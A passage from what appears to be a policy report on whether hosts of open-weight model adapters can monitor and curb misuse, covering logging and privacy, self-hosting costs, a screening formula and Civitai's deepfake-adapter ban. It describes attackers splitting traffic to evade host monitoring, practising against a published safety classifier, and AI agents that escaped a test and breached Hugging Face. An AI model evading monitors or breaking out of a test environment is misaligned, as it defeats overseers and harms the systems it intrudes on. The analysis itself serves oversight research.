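A host may have too little traffic to recognise a pattern. Someone using an open-weight model for an attack can send the network scans to one host and the password tests to another, so that neither sees the whole attack. Each host's customers also use many adapters, on base models that stay in use for only months, so it is hard to establish what normal traffic looks like.

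Money may matter more. The mailbox agent brings in about $13 a month on a shared pool, and half an hour of a reviewer's time would probably cost more than that. A company hosting somebody else's model may also have less reputation at stake than a developer like Anthropic, whose name is on the model when an attack becomes public. The host can close the account and hope that press coverage focuses on the model. It may also lose customers by inspecting traffic more closely if a competitor advertises that it stores none.

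Automated monitoring is cheaper than this suggests. The 30-step test run described earlier cost about 11 cents, with an average history of 10,000 tokens. If the history grew steadily, it would have ended at about 20,000. A second model at the same price could read the final history once for about 0.6 cents, or 6% of the run's cost. Reading every request in full would cost about 9 cents and nearly double the bill. Reading only at the end would be too late to stop the run, so the provider might read the history every few steps, or only when the timing and tool names look unusual.

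Hosts also have some commercial reasons to examine traffic. A thief with a stolen key runs up a bill that the real customer will dispute, and businesses want to know when an intruder is using their account. These reasons give a host less incentive to investigate a customer who pays on time than to catch someone abusing a customer's account.

### The privacy objection

The mailbox agent's prompts contain messages from people who never agreed to let the provider read them. If providers routinely kept such prompts, they would build up a large store of private letters, business plans and medical details that thieves could steal or courts could demand.

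Chan and colleagues worry more broadly that as people hand more of their activities to agents, records about agents become records about people. Agents may even be easier to watch than people because their activity passes through a central company, and that company or a government could abuse the access. Data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR may also treat the logs as personal data.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention. Some must follow rules about who may see legal papers or drug-safety reports, and an outside reviewer who read them could break those rules.

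A provider could keep only metadata, as in the invented record. This would preserve the timing, volumes and tool names, which are useful for spotting an agent working alone, but the provider couldn't tell whether the agent was deleting newsletters or destroying evidence. Metadata can also be sensitive, since a provider could learn something about a person from their use of a tool called "order_prescription".

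Another option is to run a classifier on the text as it passes through and store only the result. AWS described roughly this arrangement in June 2026, saying it could use classifier scores to find recurring behaviour without storing prompts or outputs. Without the text, investigators can't check whether the classifier was right or search past traffic for something new. If they learn in December that a certain phrase identifies an attacker, they can't look for that phrase in November's traffic.

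OpenAI hopes to extend this method across many requests. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its existing checks for zero-retention customers evaluate each interaction individually, and previews a system called Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI announced the system in August without releasing the technical details, and The Next Web observed that outsiders couldn't yet check the claim that it traces patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the text.

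A provider could also keep the text briefly and restrict who reads it. Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the conversations it retains under its 30-day rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records every access. Thirty days is long enough to cover the ten-day GTG-1002 investigation. It would also cover the three weeks of attacks with the stolen key if somebody noticed them soon after they ended, but it is too short for the slow harms that concern Chan and colleagues.

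Anthropic's newer scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a moving window of recent traffic and send any warnings to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must then have staff to handle these warnings.

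Sending warnings to the customer works well if someone has stolen a bank's key, because the bank wants to know. But if the customer is the attacker, the attacker gets the warning. Anthropic offers the scheme only to eligible organisations, which reduces that risk. A host that opens accounts for anyone with an email address would need to receive at least some of the warnings itself.

Finally, a provider could keep records sealed until somebody has a legal reason to open them. Chan and colleagues suggest varying how much detail an outside party sees and how many records it gets. A researcher might receive only totals, while an investigator with a compelling need, or the approval of an independent adjudicator, could see one named user's records. This protects customers from casual snooping, but it works only if the provider has kept records. A court order served on a host that keeps no traffic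 records will produce little beyond account and billing details.

### Keeping content from the provider

All these arrangements depend on the provider keeping its promises. Confidential computing uses hardware to reduce how much the customer must trust the provider. The processor runs the serving software in an isolated area and encrypts that area's memory, so even the machine's operators can't read it. The hardware also computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer's program checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version the customer trusts. If both checks pass, the program encrypts the prompt so that only software in the isolated area can read it, then sends it. The response comes back encrypted too.

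Running a language model this way requires support from the GPU as well as the main processor. On a shared pool, many customers' requests would pass through the same isolated area, so each customer would also have to trust the serving software to keep her requests separate from the others.

The provider would still see the account, the time of each request and roughly how much text went each way. It might see the adapter's name, if the server needs it to route the request. It wouldn't see the tool descriptions, calls or results. If a customer encrypted her adapter so that only the isolated software could open it, the provider couldn't examine the adapter's weights either.

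Oversight could still happen inside the isolated area, because the provider chooses what software runs there. It could include a classifier that reads each run and lets out only a warning, or a test that the adapter has to pass before it loads. If the provider published the code, customers could confirm that nothing else leaves. But an attacker could download the same classifier and practise against it until an attack got through. The provider could keep the classifier's weights secret and publish only a hash of them, but customers would then have to trust the provider's account of what the classifier looks for.

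## How easily can a user do without the provider?

If a customer doesn't trust a provider with her prompts, or the provider has refused her adapter, she can run the same files elsewhere. The developer with the mailbox still has her adapter and can download the base model, but she also needs software to run them and a machine with enough memory.

### What other people can still see

| Where the adapter runs | What somebody else can normally see | Who can stop it |
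|---|---|---|
| Another inference provider | The adapter, the account, every request and response | That provider |
| A rented GPU server | The account, payments, hours of use, GPU load, network volume | The server's owner, by closing the account |
| A decentralised network | Pieces of the computation, spread over many machines | No single party |
| Her own computer | Only what the agent sends to outside services | Nobody who supplies the computing |

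Moving to another inference provider takes the least work. The developer uploads the adapter again and changes a web address and a model name in her scaffold. The new provider has to support her base model and the adapter's rank. It can see everything the old one could, but it won't know that another company refused the adapter unless the two share records.

A user who rents a GPU server gets a bare machine, copies her files to it and starts an inference engine such as vLLM. The server's owner knows who pays and how hard the GPUs are working. It could in principle copy the machine's disk or memory, but customers would regard that as a serious breach, so in normal use it doesn't see which model she is running.

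Some GPU clouds see a little more than that. Runpod, which rents GPUs to AI developers, published a report in March 2026 on what its customers run. According to BriefGlance's *AI's Reality Check* (2026), Runpod found from anonymised platform traffic and GPU data that Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama as the language model its customers most often host themselves. Runpod presumably learns this from customers who start a model through its ready-made tools. Knowing that a machine runs Qwen doesn't tell Runpod which adapter is attached or what the agent is doing.

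A decentralised network splits a model's layers among computers that belong to different people. Each computer does its part of the calculation and passes the result to the next. No company can cut a user off by closing an account, but the owner of a computer that handles the early layers may be able to reconstruct much of the user's text. An adapter changes matrices inside the layers, so each owner also has to load the part of it that applies to their layers. Generating each token takes several transfers over the internet, which makes a thirty-step task slow. For most people, a rented server is simpler and more private.

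The developer needs nobody's permission to run the adapter on her own computer. But the agent still has to reach the mailbox, so the company that runs the mail service sees the same 37 deletions as before and can block them.

### Leaving with the files

The software is free. Some programs load an adapter separately, and others are easier to use with a merged model.

| Program | Usual setting | Separate adapters |
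|---|---|---|
| vLLM, SGLang | Servers with one or more GPUs | Yes |
| Hugging Face PEFT | Scripts and experiments | Yes |
| llama.cpp | Home computers and small servers | Yes, after converting the file |
| Ollama | Home computers | Yes, for some model families |
| LM Studio, Jan | Home computers, through a graphical interface | Simpler to merge first |

A customer who trained her adapter at a provider may not have a copy of it yet. Fireworks AI lets her download it and supplies a short script that merges it with the base model so she can use it elsewhere. Businesses want this option because it protects them if the provider raises its prices or drops their base model.

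According to the instructions, Fireworks AI's copy of a base model may differ from the one on Hugging Face, so a customer who pairs her adapter with the public copy could get worse results without knowing why. She should also merge the adapter into the model at 16 bits and then compress the result with the original model's compression scheme, because a different scheme can lower the quality without her noticing. A careful amateur can deal with both problems, but this sort of trouble makes people prefer to pay a host.

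### How much memory it takes

The memory needed for a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. An adapter adds almost nothing, since even a large one is about 240 MB.

| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware for the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary home computer |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB | A gaming card with 24 or 32 GB |
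| 397 billion | 794 GB | 199 GB | Three or four 80 GB GPUs |
| 1.05 trillion | 2,100 GB | 525 GB | About eight 80 GB GPUs |

The model in the last row is the size of Mistral Large 4. Seven 80 GB GPUs would hold its weights with only 35 GB left for the attention cache, so eight is more realistic. On a home computer running a small model, an agent's long history can also take up several gigabytes of memory, which may be as much as the compressed weights.

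Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. This makes them faster, but the whole model still has to be in memory, because the next token may use different parameters.

Nearly everyone who downloads the largest open-weight models lacks the hardware to run them. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.56 TB even in its compressed release, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The vLLM developers call for at least eight NVIDIA GB300 GPUs to run it, and more than one machine for production traffic. At the low end of data-centre hardware, a compressed version of Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small fits on a single B300 GPU.

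### Renting a machine or paying by the token

Rental prices vary a lot between suppliers and from week to week. In May 2026, syndicAI, which sets up models on rented GPUs, advertised eight RTX 5090 gaming cards for about $3.28 an hour on spot markets, where owners sell spare capacity that they may take back at short notice. Together the cards have 256 GB of memory, enough for the 397-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. The price is only a rough guide, because it is a sales claim and several months old.

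Running that machine all day costs $78.72. The mailbox agent's million tokens read and 100,000 written a day cost 42 cents on Fireworks AI's shared pool. The rented machine therefore costs as much as about 187 such agents. To serve that many, it would have to read around 2,200 tokens a second and write around 220, which it could probably manage by handling many requests together. With 1,000 agents, the shared pool would cost $420 a day, while three rented machines would cost $236. (The models may differ in quality, so the break-even point is rough.)

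A light user can rent one card instead of eight, for about 41 cents an hour at the same rate. If the developer can save up her agent's work and run it in one hour each day, she pays about what the shared pool would charge, but for a smaller model. If the agent has to be ready all day, the card costs nearly $300 a month, compared with $13 for the shared pool.

Buying a graphics card makes sense mainly for people who want one anyway. In August 2025, the research institute Epoch AI put the price of an RTX 5090 at under $2,500. That would pay for about 16 years of the mailbox agent on the shared pool, at 42 cents a day. But someone who already owns a gaming computer pays only for electricity, perhaps 10 cents an hour.

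These comparisons assume that the host charges by the token. A customer who already pays Fireworks AI or Together AI for dedicated GPUs would only replace one hourly bill with another by leaving. When those two companies took adapters off their shared pools, they removed one of the best reasons for a small customer to stay. Weights & Biases' customers still pay by the token, so they would give up more.

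Large businesses can save money by running models themselves. @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026), a Japanese article on a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, describes how the payments company Stripe cut its inference costs by 73% by running open models on vLLM. Stripe handles 50 million calls a day this way on a third of the GPUs. The drop in GPUs suggests that Stripe was already running its own, in which case much of the saving came from better software rather than from leaving a host.

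Hosted prices are also changing. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that the average price per token on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, fell by 23.2% in August 2026. In the same month, DeepSeek at least doubled its output prices.

### How capable are the models people can run themselves?

With a large budget, a user can run models that come close to the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used another index and put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December, and the best American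 one, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind. These figures count from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score, so private models inside the laboratories could make the true gap longer.

The lag differs by skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model for cyber tasks, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. That level of skill is still dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, includes a report from 29 October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

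In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that someone with a single gaming graphics card could run models as capable as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer because developers tend to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

Epoch AI's 2026 figures fit that range. A hosted Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, released in February 2026, scored 144.9 on the capabilities index. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score ten months earlier, in April 2025. At 4 bits, the Qwen model's weights would be 17.5 GB, small enough to fit on a gaming card. However, compression might reduce the model's accuracy, and the hosted version may differ from the downloadable one.

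Mozilla compared models by the hardware they need, using a different index. As of 1 September 2026, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 40, which was 23 points below the top. Mozilla doesn't limit the single GPU to consumer cards, so a home user's best model may score lower.

General indexes are only a weak guide to how well models work as agents. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the test of command-line work, Pan and colleagues' adapter brought a 32-billion-parameter model to 31.8%, and further training brought *ReTerm*'s 9-billion-parameter model to about 35%. Both models would fit on a gaming card at 4 bits. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists a score of 88.3% for Kimi K3 on version 2.1 of the benchmark, half a point below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the results Mozilla lists come from the models'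 developers, and the benchmark versions and scaffolds differ, so the exact size of the gap between 35% and 88% means little. Still, it is clear enough that an agent on a rack of expensive GPUs can do much more than one on a home computer, though the smaller agent can do some real work.

Newer small models may have narrowed this gap. Petronella Technology Group's *Self-Hosted LLM Benchmarks* (2026) gives a 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B a coding score of 0.984 on one 96 GB workstation card, against 0.987 for the best model on four data-centre GPUs. That version's weights take up about 13.5 GB, so a gaming card could hold them too. But this is a consultancy's own test, and it is probably too easy to separate the models, since models of very different sizes score close to 1. It also covers coding, which doesn't necessarily involve keeping to a goal through a long task.

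A provider's refusal to run an adapter has the most effect when the base model is in the middle of the size range, where it is too big for a home computer but still improves a lot with training.

### How many people already run their own?

No reliable figure exists for the share of open-weight use that is self-hosted. The widely quoted numbers measure traffic through intermediaries. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, reports that open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. This reflects the models' popularity among customers of hosts and excludes anyone running a model on their own machine.

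Surveys of developers have a similar problem. In May 2026, the research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. They found that 79% used open models, but that figure includes both developers who call a model such as Qwen through Fireworks AI and those who run it on their own computers. Download counts don't show how many developers run models themselves either. Hugging Face had recorded 942 million downloads of Qwen models by March 2026, but an automated system may download the same model every time it starts, and many people try a model only once.

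In the survey, 27% of developers named the cost of computing as a difficulty of using open models, 24% named maintenance and 23% named the complexity of deployment. Only 12% reported no major challenge. Of those who used open models, 51% had them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. Deployments completed with a vendor's help reached production more often than those a company built alone, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly half of open-source AI projects never reach production* (2026).

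Toolradar, a software guide, lists the work a team takes on when it leaves a hosted service, including GPU scheduling, batching, monitoring, safety filtering and keeping the system running. A business with thousands of users needs to do all of this, but someone who wants to misuse one adapter on one machine can skip most of it and will skip the safety filtering. So the guide probably overstates how hard it would be for that person to leave.

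### Good reasons to leave

In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and obtained some internal datasets and credentials. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its security team first gave the attack log, which had more than 17,000 events, to frontier models behind commercial interfaces. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker.

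Hugging Face's team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own infrastructure. The team's analysis agents reconstructed the timeline and identified which credentials the attacker had touched, in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, within Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the intruders were its own models, which had gained internet access during a test. It also confirmed that Hugging Face was already investigating with open models when the two companies' teams first made contact.

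Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident. It adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

The safeguards that blocked Hugging Face belonged to commercial frontier models. A company hosting GLM-5.2 with lighter filters might have accepted the same log, but the credentials would then have gone to an outside company during a breach, which few security teams would want. If hosts of open-weight models start screening adapters and filtering tool calls more strictly, they will also turn away more people in Hugging Face's position.

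A host could reduce that problem by finding out more about who is asking. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the provider could have made a narrow exception if it had been able to check that the logs came from Hugging Face's own systems and that an authorised team was studying them. OpenMined, a non-profit, is developing technology for such checks, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It also accepts that hosting has advantages, because a host can monitor for abuse and is a legally identifiable party to hold to account.

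Other users want protection from a sudden loss of service. @IT recounts from Mozilla's report that on 12 June 2026 a US export order required Anthropic to stop serving Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't determine users' nationality in real time, so it had to cut off everyone. A model on a company's own machines would have kept running. The mailbox developer faces a milder version of this risk, because Fireworks AI can remove a base model from its shared pool at two weeks' notice.

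Sometimes people cannot practically use a host. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. At least eight jurisdictions have restricted certain hosted services, and some companies there forbid staff to use a hosted service but run the same model's weights in-house.

All these people look the same to a provider as someone leaving to escape its rules, so a downloaded adapter or a closed account is very weak evidence of bad intent.

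### How much misuse screening could still stop

If anyone can run the same files elsewhere, screening by providers might seem pointless. The usual reply is that many people won't go to the trouble. A hosted service is convenient, it can handle thousands of requests at once, and it takes little skill to use. A simple formula shows how much depends on this:

$$\text{share stopped} = h \times d \times (1 - m)$$

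Here $h$ is the share of harmful use that starts at hosts that screen, $d$ is the share of that use the hosts detect and block, and $m$ is the share of blocked users who carry on somewhere else.

Suppose $h$ is 0.6, $d$ is 0.5 and $m$ is 0.7. Of 100 harmful users, 60 start at a host that screens. The hosts block 30 of them, and 21 of those move elsewhere, so 9 stop. Nobody has measured these quantities for agentic adapters. The closest precedent is websites that have had to remove image adapters. The numbers here are invented, except for one detection rate in the table below, which Egler and colleagues measured for an auditor using standard harmful requests.

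| Case | $h$ | $d$ | $m$ | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 9% |
| Small model that runs at home | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5% |
| Model that needs eight data-centre GPUs | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 27% |
| Detection no better than standard harmful requests | 0.6 | 0.194 | 0.7 | 3.5% |
| Half of the hosts' harmful users leave in advance, at random | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 4.5% |
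| Half leave in advance, all of whom would have moved anyway | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 9% |

Model size changes the result most because it affects two of the three quantities. Most people start with a host when a model needs a rack of GPUs, and a blocked user then has to find, pay for and set up expensive machines. Fewer people start with a host if the model runs on a home computer, and nearly everyone who is blocked can carry on. With the invented values, the share of users stopped is 18 times higher for the large model than for the small one. A provider with limited time should therefore screen adapters for its large base models first.

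Rented servers weaken this effect. Three of syndicAI's eight-card machines would have enough memory for a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, and at the advertised price they would together cost about $10 an hour. Splitting one model over three machines is awkward and slow, but a skilled and well-funded group could manage it, or pay more for better hardware. Unless the owners of those servers also check their customers, $m$ for such a group is probably close to 1 whatever the size of the model.

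The last two rows of the table cover users who leave before anyone blocks them, perhaps because a host has announced that it will start screening. If a random 30 of the 60 harmful users leave, the share stopped also halves, to 4.5%. This could happen if users find it easy to choose a different host at the start but hard to move once they have built everything around one.

But if all 30 who leave early would have moved anyway after being blocked, the result doesn't change. Of the original 60, 42 would have moved if blocked and 18 would have given up. After the early departures, 12 of the first group and all 18 of the second remain. The hosts still block half of these 30, including 9 who give up. However, the hosts no longer hold the adapter files of the users who left or any record of their requests, so a provider that wanted evidence more than prevention might prefer to say little about its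 tests.

The formula leaves out some benefits of screening. A blocked user who moves elsewhere may lose a week, or settle for a weaker model that does less damage. Others may hear about the screening and never start. The formula also treats all harmful users alike, which probably makes screening look better than it is. If the most skilled users do most of the harm and are also the most likely to move, stopping 9% of harmful users prevents less than 9% of the harm.

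The result also depends on whether other hosts screen adapters. If only Fireworks AI did, a blocked customer could be running again at a competitor within the hour. If every large host applied a similar test, more harmful use would start at a host that screens, and a blocked user would have to rent or buy a machine. With $h$ at 0.8 and $m$ at 0.5, the share stopped rises from 9% to 20% with the same test.

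## What happened when hosts of image adapters had to remove some?

The best evidence of what users do when a host removes their adapters comes from image models. Civitai is a website where people share adapters for open-weight image models, and it also runs the models for users who don't want to download them. In May 2025 it banned content depicting real people and then deleted at least 50,000 models made to imitate them. Most of these models were probably adapters.

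### A catalogue with a generator attached

An image adapter adjusts a base model's matrices much as a language adapter does. With an adapter trained on photographs of a particular woman, the base model can draw her in almost any scene a user describes. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected Civitai's public records and found 9,948 full models and 221,304 adapters as of 19 January 2025.

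A user can run an adapter at home or generate pictures on Civitai's site, where she picks a model, types a description and pays in Buzz, a virtual currency that cost $5 for 5,000 units. For a time, OctoML took the prompts and generated the images on Amazon's servers, according to *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, by the technology news outlet 404 Media. Any of the three companies could therefore, in principle, have refused a request. 404 Media had found OctoML executives saying that some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography".

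Civitai's image records include the models and adapters behind each picture, identified by number or by file fingerprint.

The site also paid people to make adapters. Users could tip a maker in Buzz or post a "bounty", a request with a reward for the best result. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* found at least one bounty for a private person with no significant online presence. Most bounties asked for LoRA adapters, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), which points out that adapters are reusable. The buyer of an adapter can keep making new pictures instead of receiving just one, and can pass the file on.

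### How many adapters depicted real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, used Civitai's API to list every model that its maker had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439 such models up to December 2024, with about 14.9 million downloads in total. About 80% were LoRA adapters. Wagner and Cetinic instead counted adapters with a "person of interest" flag in the site's records, and found 33,804.

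The similar totals are reassuring, although makers could leave out the tag. By the end of 2024, makers were adding almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models a month, which may help explain why Civitai had at least 50,000 to delete a few months later.

Hawkins and colleagues read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of image model. They judged that about 2,080 were meant to depict identifiable people, and 96% of those depicted women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of them and Hugging Face 197. For ethical reasons they generated no pictures, so they did not test whether the variants could do what their makers advertised.

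Making one of these adapters took little effort. Makers reported using as few as 20 photographs, and a tutorial advertised training in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

Before the ban, Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people on its pages, but it didn't clearly prohibit adapters that could produce them. A maker could follow the letter of the rules by choosing modest sample pictures. Civitai couldn't see how people used the file on their own computers.

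### The ban

Payment companies had begun to force changes by April 2025. That month, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped makers from earning money on content depicting real people, and made that content harder to find.

Civitai still lost card payments after taking these steps. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* describes the company's announcement that card payments would stop on Friday 23 May. From then on, users couldn't buy Buzz or start memberships.

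On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced that the site would remove every model and image depicting a real person, however innocent. Civitai was about to lose its card processor and was looking for new payment partners. The update said the removal was required "to continue conversations with specialist payment partners", with a deadline that week.

404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also partly attributed the ban to new rules in the US and Europe. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, took effect in part that same week. The law covers AI-generated images but is aimed at publishing them, so an adapter host could have argued that it distributed only tools, but that argument would not have satisfied the payment companies' demand.

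Other pressures followed, and they acted on different things.

| Date | Source of pressure | What changed | What it acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Payment companies | Likeness content stopped earning money and became harder to find | Files and pictures |
| 22 May 2025 | Possible new payment partners | Civitai announced the removal of all real-person content | Files and pictures |
| 23 May 2025 | Card processor | Users could no longer buy Buzz by card | The whole company |
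| July 2025 | Journalists | Hugging Face removed some re-uploaded adapters | Individual files |
| 30 July 2025 | Stability AI, which developed Stable Diffusion | Its core models left Civitai's generator | Running the models |
| 2025 | UK regulation | People in the UK lost normal access to Civitai | The whole site |

The Stability AI case comes closest to control at the inference layer. The company changed its terms to prohibit generating sexually explicit content, and according to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), Civitai had to remove the models from its generator to comply. A developer can use its licence this way against a business that runs its models publicly, but it would have trouble even finding a person who runs a downloaded copy at home.

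Payment companies have a similar limitation. A company that sells image generation needs a way to take money, because somebody has to pay for the GPUs, but a volunteer who stores files on somebody else's free hosting service doesn't need one.

Civitai did not fully enforce its ban. In February 2026, Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in* cited MIT Technology Review's finding that old deepfake requests and the responses to them were still on the site.

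### Where the files went

Users started copying models before the removals. They organised on Discord, a chat service, in early May, after Civitai signalled that payment companies were forcing changes. Under the ban, uploaders had "a short period of time" to retrieve their files. Some Discord members shared a program that moved Civitai models to Hugging Face in batches.

In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 copies of deleted models were on Hugging Face. Wagner and Cetinic had given the reporter a spreadsheet of the deleted models' names, old addresses and fingerprints. He entered these into a search page that the archivists had built, which linked each deleted model to its copies.

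That is about a tenth of the 50,000 deletions, and it is a minimum because it covers only one host and one archive. But it can't be used to estimate $m$ in the earlier formula (the share of blocked users who carry on elsewhere), because it counts files, not people. A single copy can serve thousands of users, and many people had presumably saved the adapters they wanted.

On Hugging Face, the copies had names like "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. A list of fingerprints did find them, so Hugging Face could have used the same list to remove the exact copies.

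Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions. Hawkins and colleagues thought its policy prohibited content published without the consent of the people represented, while 404 Media found nothing in it that explicitly forbade models of real people. After Transformer sent the company links to particular models for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Hugging Face removed some of them and left others. A year later, Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reported that a study by AI Forensics, a European non-profit, still found tools for sexual deepfakes on Hugging Face.

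The archive has lasted. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites for image models advertised for uses that at least one major site restricts, mostly sexual content and copyrighted characters. The archive listed 8,318 of them, including 997 that Civitai had already removed. The largest single movement of models to the archive came on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first round of new rules and a month before the ban on real people. New uploads of such models to Civitai barely changed, at 451 in April and 446 in May, so many makers were apparently using both sites.

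Much of the archive is stored on Hugging Face, and few people maintain it. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 files to 942 repositories and 424 accounts. Most of the repositories had no description or an empty one, which gives moderators little information. Still, a host could disrupt a large part of the archive by looking for accounts that upload known files, without testing any models.

Only 935 of the 23,947 models in that study depicted real people, whereas Hawkins and colleagues had counted 34,439 on Civitai alone. The actual drop may be smaller than the difference between these counts, because the later study searched for keywords in public descriptions and would miss an adapter called "Test model". The number that a newcomer could find by typing in a name probably did fall.

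People who wanted these adapters could still learn where to look. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that 98.7% of the models for sexual images shared on 4chan, an anonymous forum, came through a single archive. Of the models in that archive, 63% had disappeared from their original site at least once. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief spike in the sharing of adapters and related tools on 4chan in July and August 2025. The paper suggests that Civitai's ban may have pushed people there, though the two-month delay makes the connection uncertain. In an exchange that September, a user recommended a maker who shared adapters only by torrent (directly between users' computers) "because he is American". Fear of the law had apparently changed how that maker distributed his files but had not stopped him from making them.

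### Whether fewer people made the images

No study appears to have measured whether Civitai's ban led people to make fewer sexual images of real people. The best evidence concerns two other events from the same spring. The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025, and a week later MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, shut down after losing a service provider.

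In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tracked three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. They compared each forum's deepfake section with a combination of its other pornographic sections that had followed the same trend before the events. On one forum, deepfake posts rose above the comparison by an average of 737 a week. On 4chan's request board, where 86% of a sample of threads asked for fake sexual images, the excess was 3,294 a week. If the events had deterred people, deepfake posts should have fallen below the comparison.

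This is evidence against a general collapse, but weaker evidence that the total grew. Forums that stay open will gain posts when a rival closes, even if many of the rival's users give up. Activity on one forum had begun to rise in March, before either event, and 4chan had been offline for part of April. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also count posts by people who joined a forum, so their data would miss somebody who made pictures on Civitai for himself and then stopped.

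That missing group matters most for inference providers. Some of Civitai's users must have relied on the generator because they had no suitable graphics card or didn't want to install anything. Civitai's records could show how many pictures its generator had made with the banned adapters, but not what those users did next.

### How well the case fits agentic adapters

Civitai could find the files much more easily than a host of agentic adapters could. A likeness adapter usually has the person's name in its title and sample pictures beside it. Wagner and Cetinic identified 8,243 people largely from the adapters' names and tags. An agentic adapter may come with no such clues. Agentic adapters are therefore more like the renamed copies on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face mostly failed to remove until someone gave it a list.

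The person an image adapter depicts can also complain. She can recognise her own face, show the host a picture and point to the adapter with her name on it. But someone whose messages an agent deletes sees only the deletions and has no reason to suspect an adapter. Her mail provider doesn't know which adapter the agent used.

Civitai's rule was also simple to state, since it covered any adapter that imitates a real person. Even so, it removed some adapters that few people would object to, such as harmless portraits, and those that reappeared on Hugging Face included two of Vladimir Putin that somebody might want for satire. A rule for agentic adapters would be harder to write because tool use is an ordinary product feature. Payment companies also seem unlikely to demand one. They wanted to avoid being associated with pornography, and an adapter that calls functions well isn't embarrassing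 unless somebody misuses it.

In other ways, inference providers are better placed than Civitai was. Civitai published its adapters, and people had downloaded the celebrity models almost 15 million times before the ban. *From Celebrities to Anyone* concludes that sites should focus on stopping harmful models before publication, because deleting them afterwards achieves little. Inference providers often keep a customer's adapter private, so strangers have had no chance to copy it. If a provider refuses to run the adapter, the customer still has the file, but volunteers have no public collection to save.

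Many image models also run on a gaming computer, so losing Civitai's generator was only an inconvenience for people who owned such a computer. Civitai's experience therefore probably overstates how easily a customer could keep using a removed agentic adapter if it needs a very large base model.

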